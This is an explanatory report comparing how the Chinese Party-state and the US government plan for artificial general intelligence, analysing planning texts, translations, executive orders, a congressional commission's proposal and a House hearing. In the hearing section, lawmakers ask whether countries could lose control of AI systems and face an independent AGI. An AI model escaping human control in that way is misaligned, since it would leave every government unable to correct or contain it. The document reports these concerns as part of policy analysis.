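# How the Chinese Communist Party and the US government are planning for artificial general intelligence

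## What AGI means, who decides in each country, and how intentions can be inferred

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and both governments now refer to general or "super" intelligence in official documents. Neither government makes its intentions plain, so observers have to infer them from plans, laws, budgets, military appointments and diplomatic texts, which the two states produce in very different ways.

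### The terms

Researchers disagree about what AGI is, and their definitions differ enough to matter for policy. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, and count a score of 100% as AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues prefer to define AGI in economic terms, as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

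Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many forecasters now think both dates are too late, but the 69-year gap between them came from the difference in what the researchers were asked. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, players' policy advice also varied sharply with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Some critics would drop the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most definitions because they use human cognition as the yardstick, and it argues that human cognition is not general.

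Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In American documents, it is distinct from "Super Intelligence" with capitals, which has been the US government's official name for AI of every kind since 29 September 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier" in roughly this sense, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology advances. A rule about frontier models can therefore make sense even to an official who doesn't believe AGI is possible. Compute is the processing power and hardware needed to train and run models.

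Diffusion means the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it later changes society. The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector, although software spreads faster than wiring.

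A government can want AI to spread widely without having a plan for AGI. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in China's current plan, up from six in the previous one. Johanna Costigan finds a single reference in the current plan to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either AGI or general-purpose AI. American texts are similarly imprecise. President Trump's January 2025 order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, commits the country to "global AI dominance" and uses an existing statutory definition of AI that is broad enough to cover a film-recommendation system.

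Even a text that names AGI may not define it. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to decide what counts as AGI.

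### Who decides in China

China has two chains of authority, one in the Communist Party and one in the state, and the Party's is senior. The Party's Central Committee formally chooses the Politburo, the smaller leadership group under Xi Jinping. The state's cabinet is the State Council, and its legislature is the National People's Congress (NPC). Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, published after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, that the Party holds the real power and exercises it through direct reporting lines and through Party committees inside state bodies.

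In Sheehan's account, four agencies matter most for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces the binding rules, and is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads the AI+ initiative to put AI to use across industry, science, services and government, and apparently coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds major national projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and technical standards. Sheehan calls parts of this picture informed speculation, because outsiders see little of the bargaining between agencies.

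Their common reference point is the Five-Year Plan, the 15th of which covers 2026 to 2030. On 12 March 2026 the NPC approved the outline of that plan and, on the same day, a law on how to make such plans. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) presents the law as a codification of existing practice. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), which prints the final text beside three drafts, allows a reader to follow the procedure article by article:

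1. The Party Central Committee issues recommendations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated those for the current plan, and Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, traces them to priorities that Party leaders had already laid out at earlier meetings.
2. The State Council organises the drafting of an outline, with its planning department, the NDRC, doing the work alongside other ministries.
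3. The Party leadership and the State Council review the draft. Only then does the NPC examine and approve it.
4. The planning department draws up implementing opinions, and ministries and regions set their own measures.

The Party thus acts twice before the legislature votes, and any later change to the plan also needs the Party's consent. The law gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central government funds. It also requires superiors to consider, in performance reviews, how well each region and department has carried out the plan.

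Ministries act on some instructions faster than this. Xi issued directives on AI at a Politburo session on 25 April 2025. On 3 June MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, convened a meeting to turn them into work on computing supply, industrial datasets and standards, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*. Agencies also often issue measures jointly. In May 2026, two months after the outline passed, Trivium China, a consultancy, reported that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

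Local governments and companies make the remaining decisions. The State Council's 2017 AI plan involved both, along with ministries and research institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They do not always do what Beijing wants. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, describes local officials who raced to build data centres to hit targets, often without regard to demand or grid capacity. The new plan tries to restrain them. Rapid local construction is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has made a decision about AGI.

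Specialists disagree about companies' relationship with the state. The Jamestown article describes firms such as DeepSeek as taking on quasi-public obligations in return for capital, contracts and state data. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina forum, thinks the state doesn't tell firms which models to build but uses subsidies and procurement to make its preferred course the cheapest. In either account, a company's ambitions are not necessarily the Party's. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and officials have tolerated this goal without making it the country's main aim.

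### Who decides in the United States

American authority is divided, and no document ranks above the others as the Five-Year Plan does in China. The president instructs federal agencies through executive orders. The January 2025 order, for example, gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. An order works quickly, but the next president can revoke it, it cannot appropriate money, and it binds private companies only where an existing statute gives the government that power.

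Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows the limits. According to the White House's fact sheet on the order (2026), it instructs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal and military systems. The order only encourages developers of advanced models to give the government access 30 days before release.

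Agencies turn orders and statutes into rules, contracts, tests and export licences, but only Congress can pass statutes and appropriate money. Congress puts much of its AI legislation in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because it is one of the few bills that must pass every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Other proposals never become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that this happened to a ten-year ban on state-level AI rules, which the House passed in May 2025. A bill or one chamber's vote is therefore weak evidence of what the United States will do.

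Private companies own the leading models. Costigan observes that American discussion of AGI is largely a reaction to statements from these companies, whose chief executives gain from bold predictions. When one of them promises AGI within two years, a reader in Beijing could understandably mistake the company's forecast for a national plan.

Chorzempa finds that the two countries' AI plans use similarly competitive language but differ most on the role of the state. American planners mostly want to remove obstacles to private development, while Chinese planners want the state to help build the chips, computing networks and data markets. So if the US government wanted AGI soon, the evidence might be a waived permit rather than a budget item.

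### How much each kind of evidence is worth

An action is good evidence of an intention if a government without that intention would probably not have taken it. Statements are weak evidence by this test, because officials who want investment or lighter regulation have reason to talk about winning an AI race whatever they believe about AGI. Abiri argues that officials and companies use such language strategically to resist safety rules, and quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri is arguing for regulation, but readers need not share that view to see that OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

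Spending and binding rules are better evidence of intentions because they use up resources. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a real signal because investors have "skin in the game". But investment shows only what the investor believes. If an American company borrows to build a data centre, that is weak evidence of Washington's intentions unless public money, land or permits are involved. Such actions can also serve several purposes at once, since the same data centre can run factory software or train a frontier model.

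| Evidence | What it costs a government | Why it may mislead about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and strategies | Little to publish; more in China, where central funds follow the plan | "AI" may mean ordinary automation |
| Binding rules | Enforcement effort, opposition from firms | Rules for today's models need not assume AGI |
| Public money | Funds that other programmes lose | Governments may not spend what they announce, and compute has many uses |
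| Military and intelligence bodies | Budgets and senior officials' time | The most sensitive work is secret |
| Trade controls | Lost exports, possible retaliation | The aim may be to limit a rival's conventional weapons |
| Diplomacy | Little, until a promise is specific and checkable | Negotiators take positions in order to trade them away |
| Outside studies | Nothing | Their authors mostly read the same public texts |

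Silence is harder to interpret than any of these. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst sees a 20% chance that a government runs a secret AGI programme, and an 80% chance that such a programme would escape public notice. A search that finds nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 17%. The better a state keeps secrets, the less an empty search should change the estimate. A programme big enough to train frontier models would be harder to hide than most because it needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, but Sarma and colleagues caution that the key inputs are often proprietary or difficult to verify. The US may also keep some of its planning secret. The Pentagon must report its AGI committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and then publish them, but it may put part of them in a classified annex.

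### Public disputes and closed deliberations

The US government argues about AI policy in public. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the White House had postponed the signing in May. Outsiders could compare the final order with the rejected draft, which helps a good deal in inferring motives. The comparison can also mislead, since a draft that reaches reporters may represent one faction's hopes.

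China's leaders deliberate in private and publish the result, so analysts look for meaning in small details of the texts. For example, the leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role in AI, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has publicly been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations. Sheehan has also heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group, but cannot confirm it.

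The other main way to infer intentions is to compare successive drafts, but the planning law shows that the conclusion can depend on which draft is the starting point. The drafts of September and December 2025 required the authorities to publish the mid-term evaluation of each Five-Year Plan, along with legislators' comments on it. The final text requires them to publish it "in an appropriate manner". Trivium China's *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026) reaches a conclusion that fits those two drafts. But Wei's comparison also includes the first draft, from April 2025, which contained no duty to publish the evaluation, and the final version adds a phrase about accepting public supervision. Compared with the April draft, the final law therefore increases oversight. The texts do not show who asked for the change or why.

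Careful readers can draw very different conclusions from evidence like this. Jamestown Foundation (2025) holds that China has written AGI into its state planning, with frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as two inseparable pillars. Costigan, reading the plan and the government's work report of March 2026, calls the signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" and notes that the work report omits the subject. They differ partly because they translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* differently.

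## What Chinese planning documents say about AGI

Specialists' disagreements about China's plans for general AI mostly concern seven central texts from 2017 to 2026. The disputed phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) appears in at most three of them. It is limited to a single clause in 2023 and another in 2026, and it isn't clear that the characters form a phrase in the 2017 text.

### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ initiative

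The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, issued in July 2017, called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders one item in a box of research topics as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, translates the same words as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes them as a sign that general intelligence was a research target from the start.

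The characters for *tongyong rengong zhineng* appear side by side in that item, but Chinese has no spaces between words, so "general" may describe either the AI or the mathematical models. The rest of the item covers image understanding, reasoning and decisions on incomplete information, so DigiChina's translation is the more natural one. Later in the same article, Johnson also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the phrase by name. His other quotation from the plan, about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", is even weaker evidence. In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data not used in training, which narrow systems such as good spam filters can also do.

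A more ambitious but less noticed line in the 2017 plan sets the aim of building hybrid systems of people and machines "where learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This is better evidence of interest in human-level AI than any passage containing the word "general", although it is one of dozens of research aims. The plan's numerical targets are for industrial output, with the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion by 2030. The head of the NDRC again cited a projection of 10 trillion yuan by 2030 in March 2026, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a commentary from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

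The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018. At these sessions, members hear from an expert and then Xi Jinping speaks. In Johnson's translation, Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" and called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition. His call for disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems repeated the 2017 plan almost word for word. He did not mention general AI. Johnson thinks the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, and it may have, but Xi could have said the same things if he only wanted better algorithms and chips.

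The Politburo first used the phrase in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. One sentence in the readout of a meeting on the economy instructed officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, foster an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. Xi held another study session on AI in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and called for advances in basic theory, for hardware and software under Chinese control, and for companies to lead the integration of AI with industry. Johnson calls the session "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon", but the readout does not contain the approved term for AGI, which Xi could have used if he had wanted to endorse it.

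The State Council's August 2025 opinions on carrying the AI+ initiative further, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), are instructions to ministries and provinces. They cover science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, and have the clearest numerical targets of the seven texts. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

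In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, regards the percentages as signals to Party cadres and firms about where to direct their efforts, rather than as targets that anyone will enforce. The first field in the opinions is AI for scientific discovery. The opinions also support research along various AI paths, according to the summary that CSET attached to its translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*.

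The opinions make agents and large models the basis of an intelligent economy, and Johnson concludes from this that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But none of the passages he quotes contains *tongyong rengong zhineng* (artificial general intelligence). The benchmark is an adoption rate, and a country could reach 90% with phones that run today's assistants.

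### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

The Party's Central Committee met from 20 to 23 October 2025 and adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan. The recommendations repeated the AI+ programme and added an aim, quoted by Arcesati, to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI". They did not mention general AI, so that clause must have entered the plan between October and March, while the NDRC and other ministries were turning the recommendations into an outline. The Party leadership reviewed the ministries' draft and so accepted the clause, but may not have asked for it.

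In the adopted outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, the clause on general AI is in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms. The full sentence encourages innovation in technologies such as multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"). The clause is twelve characters long, in a document of about 140 pages and 62 chapters. Its wording is identical in the version that went to the National People's Congress, *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), though the final text differs from the draft elsewhere, for example in a new phrase about tolerating failure in basic research.

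The clause's brevity is weak evidence of how much AGI matters to the drafters, since AI agents get only three characters in the same sentence, and within two months three agencies had issued a policy document devoted to them. The verb "explore" is more informative, because drafters of Five-Year Plans use verbs to grade commitments. In the chapters on AI, they "accelerate breakthroughs" in basic theory, "fully implement" the AI+ initiative and "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. For chips and a few other technologies, they allow "extraordinary measures". "Explore" is much milder and permits trials without promising that anything will come of them. Elsewhere in the outline, the drafters use it for a national balance sheet and for spring and autumn school holidays.

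EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, published an English translation titled *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It describes China as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence has no word for "actively", so English readers may get a stronger impression than the original gives.

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats "exploring" as a hedge and suggests that Beijing doubts that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI. Concordia AI similarly finds no confidence in any single trajectory. The plural "paths" isn't evidence for this reading, because Chinese nouns do not mark number. The technologies listed in the rest of the sentence are better evidence. American laboratories also build two of them, agents and multimodal models, which handle text, images and sound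 together. Embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) and swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together) are different approaches. Swarm intelligence was already a priority in the 2017 plan. In April 2025, Shanghai's government listed embodied, group and brain-inspired intelligence among the subfields of general AI. If the national drafters were using a similar classification, the technologies in the sentence are the candidate paths.

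The clause's wording predates the national plan. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures on general AI that, in the Chinese text Johnson quotes, included "exploring new paths" towards it, using the same verb and the same noun for "paths" as the national plan. Municipal officials had therefore used this wording for nearly three years before the national plan adopted it. Its adoption looks more like consolidation than a new decision, but inclusion in a Five-Year Plan still matters because officials use the plan to justify their actions.

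Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's forum on the plan that this clause is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI. Another candidate is in the draft's box on frontier technology, where the entry for brain science ends with an instruction to "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", but the rest of the entry is mainly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The same box's entry for AI covers chips, software, model architectures and safety research but doesn't mention general intelligence, so the instruction reads as one research community's long-standing project.

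### What such a clause sets in motion

The planning law ties central funds and officials' performance reviews to the plan's major tasks, but these are hard to apply to the clause on general AI, which has no lead agency, budget or date. The outline's chapter on objectives includes numerical targets for grain, fine dust in the air and research spending, which is to grow by at least 7% a year, but none for what AI should be able to do. Superiors would therefore have no target against which to judge whether a governor had neglected general AI.

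The 2017 plan shows how such plans are usually followed up. MIIT, the industry ministry, wrote an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* shows that it centred on manufacturing and applications. The 2017 plan also fed into a national research programme that invites bids each year. The programme's draft guide for 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), opens with a topic on theory, algorithms and chips for "more general" AI. Applicants could choose any part of the topic, but their results had to be tangible and specific. The next topic, on AI in education, required 85% accuracy in predicting how well students learn. The guide set no such figure for general AI, presumably because nobody knew what to measure.

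Lower-level institutions start planning early. On 31 October 2025, eight days after the Central Committee's meeting closed, the planning office of Hangzhou Normal University, a provincial university, reprinted the Party's recommendations in its newsletter, *高教动态* (2025), alongside an item on how other universities were setting priorities for their own five-year plans. Professors seeking money for research on general AI can now cite the national outline in their applications, and this may turn out to be the clause's main practical effect.

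Provinces have more specific instructions on adoption, and Chongqing has followed them. The municipal government's AI plan of 31 July 2026, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of more than 90% uptake of smart devices and agents by 2030 and adds a local target of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. The city's planning commission also drafted a separate AI+ plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*. Its table of contents shows about fifteen pages on uses of AI in industry, city management, welfare, tourism and science, and five on core technology. No heading refers to general AI.

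Chongqing, however, is a manufacturing city and an unlikely place for AGI work. Beijing and Shanghai are more likely, but both had programmes with "general AI" in their titles before 2026, so it will be hard to tell whether anything they do now is a response to the outline.

### "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"

Four specialists have put the same twelve characters into English in four ways:

| Translator | Rendering |
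|---|---|
| EUCLERA | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Concordia AI | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina's forum | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

Many Chinese researchers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as the direct equivalent of "AGI", which is the obvious argument for translating it that way. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets after the phrase and treats AGI as a prospect beyond today's generative AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory with the phrase in its Chinese name, aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

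The outline's own wording is better evidence that *tongyong rengong zhineng* means something nobody has built yet. The outline calls for efforts to "explore development paths" for it, then in the next sentence to "promote" the development, in step, of general-purpose large models and industry-specific models. General-purpose models already exist, so "explore development paths" would be an odd phrase if the term meant only those models.

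Costigan argues for the translation "general-purpose AI". She says "general" in the Chinese phrase describes the range of uses a tool has, whereas American definitions of AGI usually concern how human-like its intelligence is. Ordinary usage supports her reading, since *tongyong* is the everyday word for "general-purpose" and its opposite is *zhuanyong*, "special-purpose". The outline pairs the two words for large models, and the draft does the same for quantum computers. MIIT officials also discussed general large models alongside industry-specific ones when they met in June 2025 to study Xi's instructions. Johnson cites this meeting as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the "general" models discussed there were products that Chinese companies were already selling.

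Officials and state bodies also use the full phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for technology that already exists. An article in China Electronics News (2024) stated that AI had already entered a stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng* "represented by large models". Slides from CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, describe the current *tongyong rengong zhineng* industry and give sales figures for large language models. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held a competition for innovative applications of general AI. More than 120 companies entered the first and more than 300 teams entered the second, almost certainly with applications of existing AI rather than AGI in the American sense.

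Neither translation works everywhere. "General-purpose AI" suits the competitions and the industry slides. The 2026 clause refers to something more general than current models, but no central text since the 2017 line about hybrid systems has set human performance as the goal. The funding guide's phrase "more general" may be closest to how officials think, because it treats generality as a matter of degree with no fixed endpoint. EUCLERA's wording, "general AI", doesn't specify a level of capability, and neither does the Chinese term.

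Even choosing "AGI" would not make the clause much more precise. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute, complains in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most people use the term to raise funds.

### Is AGI central to the strategy?

Johnson thinks that observers who look only for an explicit AGI goal miss how the system works. In his account, the leadership demands breakthroughs at the frontier, cities fund laboratories and contests, ministries set standards, and companies are expected to turn the results into products. He says the Party's use of "frontier" has always included general models. This is a reasonable way to read central texts, which often set a broad direction and leave the detail to others. But it also makes his thesis very hard to test, since if agents, large models and adoption rates all count as AGI policy, almost any AI policy would.

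In an October 2025 article, Johnson predicted "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment". The March outline's chapter on computing and models includes a system for evaluating models and a feasibility study for very large computing clusters, but it has no numerical target for compute or capability. The uptake target for agents predates his article. Johnson can fairly answer that the outline also uses the term AGI, which anyone who thought Beijing was indifferent to AGI would not have expected.

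Johnson has more trouble explaining the leadership's reticence about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Beijing's municipal government advertises a programme for it by name, and the phrase appears in China's most widely read planning document. Both facts would be strange if the leadership were avoiding the term so as not to alarm Washington, which is one possible explanation.

The other camp starts from how much of the plan concerns the use of AI. Concordia AI counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and Martin Chorzempa counts 52. The box on the AI+ initiative, which mentions AI 17 times, probably explains part of the difference. Concordia AI thinks the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, and that the new one is built around productive deployment. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also lists diffusion as its first lesson from the plan, and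 Arcesati contrasts that emphasis with the billions that Americans are spending on superintelligence.

Two of these four sources, Trivium China and Concordia AI, examine the clause on general AI and find it cautious. The German Marshall Fund never mentions the clause, and Arcesati wrote before the legislature adopted the outline. Their evidence shows that the plan's main focus is diffusion, but it can't show how much Beijing also wants AGI. The German Marshall Fund writes that China is not "focusing exclusively on frontier innovation", so China could still be doing a good deal of it.

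Some passages are hard to explain if Beijing only wants to spread AI through the economy. The drafters call for very large computing clusters, which can serve many small users but are especially useful for training large models. They also want faster breakthroughs in basic AI theory, and they want original and disruptive projects to make up a larger share of state-funded research. Trivium China adds that Beijing may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a concept as contested as AGI. That is a plausible guess about motives, but a government short of advanced chips might write just as cautiously even if it very much wanted AGI.

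The published texts suggest that diffusion is more likely to be the strategy than general AI, because it has targets, dates and a named programme that provinces are already copying. The government permits work on general AI and probably funds some research. Johnson's case would be much stronger if the ministries' plans for 2026 to 2030 included a funded national project for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), with an agency in charge and a reporting deadline.

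## What American planning documents say about AGI

The United States has no equivalent of the Five-Year Plan, so the evidence about its intentions is spread across an advisory report, a House hearing, several executive orders and a White House action plan. An advisory commission's call for a national AGI programme is the most explicit of these texts but has the least authority. The president's own documents set a different goal of staying ahead of other countries in every kind of AI.

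### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, put AGI at the top of the recommendations in its annual report. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers would call a system that fits the second description superintelligence.

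The commission's proposal was closer to a very large procurement programme than to the original Manhattan Project. The commission wanted Congress to let agencies sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Private companies would have kept the work, whereas the US Army ran the original project in secret and the government owned the plants.

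The commission offered little evidence that China was in such a race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that it was, but the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the report soon after publication and found almost nothing to support the claim. Until then, China's central texts had contained one clear use of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in the Politburo readout of April 2023. The commission could have argued that the United States should build AGI first whatever Beijing was doing, but it based its case on a race and so relied on facts about China that it hadn't established.

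Congress has not created the AGI programme the commission recommended. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that Trump's November 2025 order launching the mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, also compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission's stated aim is scientific discovery, not AGI. In its 2025 report, the commission proposed another national goal, for the country to be "Quantum First" by 2030. The commission sends Congress a list of recommendations every year and loses nothing by asking for too much, so its AGI recommendation is better evidence of what the commissioners wanted than of what the government intended.

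### AGI at a House hearing

Some members of Congress were taking AGI seriously by June 2025, when the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, collected their remarks in *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to align with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. She also asked whether any country that lost control, including the United States, could end up creating an independent AGI that every government would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared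 the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

Other members asked about AI that automates AI research and about outside checks on safety standards. Seth Moulton suggested an agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes". The commission had described AGI as something to acquire before China did, but these members worried about an event that could go badly for both countries and that an American company might cause.

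Hearings are not binding, however, and members were responding to witnesses who had come to alarm them. According to Transformer, the session was still mostly about beating China. In the same week, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to stop the US government from using Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which concerned products already on sale. The clearest result in law came six months later, when Congress required the Pentagon to set up its AGI committee.

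### Dominance as a goal

Trump signed his first AI order of the term on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. It revoked policies the new administration considered obstacles to innovation and directed the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to draft an action plan, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Executive Order Signed to Maintain US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Its aim was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

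Dominance is a relative goal. The United States could achieve it even if nobody built AGI, provided its rivals' systems were worse, and could build AGI and still lose dominance if China had built it first. The commission's goal of acquiring AGI was absolute. Later orders kept to the relative goal. Trump wrote in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December order against state AI laws, that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". His June 2026 order on cybersecurity and advanced models also refers to "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

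The action plan followed in July 2025. It states that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and describes itself as a roadmap for winning that race. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says the plan rests on the premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits for decades. The plan has 103 recommendations under three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, adoption, research and the testing of models. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chips and the electricity grid. The third, diplomacy and security, includes selling American AI systems abroad, restricting rivals' access to advanced chips, and guarding against biological and other threats.

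The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It comes closest when it recommends studying why models behave as they do and how to control them, and testing frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This work would be valuable if AGI arrived, but the plan justifies it by citing the shortcomings of existing systems, whose developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

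The omission was probably deliberate. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was one of the three officials who signed the plan. In August 2025 he wrote that forecasts of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels and none was gaining a clear lead. An official who believed that would have had little reason to plan for one country ending the contest by getting AGI first.

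Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also emphasised use over invention. According to the Wilson Center, he told ministers from Asia-Pacific economies in 2025 that how people used the strongest models would matter more than the models themselves. In January 2026 he summarised the plan for a House committee as three priorities: fewer barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exports of American technology. Much of this amounts to spreading the use of AI. The two governments' plans differ much less in this respect than their companies do, although observers often contrast an America that pursues AGI with a China that spreads AI through its economy. The American billions that Arcesati contrasts with China's emphasis on adoption are mostly private money.

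### What the government had carried out after a year

By 27 August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54, and was working on nine. The center could not verify the other 33 from public sources. The administration had made the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by publishing something, and the least on those that required building something or persuading a foreign government.

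| Pillar | Carried out by August 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Published tests of three Chinese models; a shared research computing programme that has supported over 600 teams; a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | A federal market in computing time, which the plan had proposed |
| Infrastructure | Fast-track permitting for the first data-centre projects; four federal sites selected by the Energy Department | Finished data centres or new electricity supply that resulted from the plan |
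| Diplomacy and security | 78 applications to an AI export programme; an AI statement signed by 35 countries | Named export packages; the new enforcement of screening for orders of synthetic DNA |

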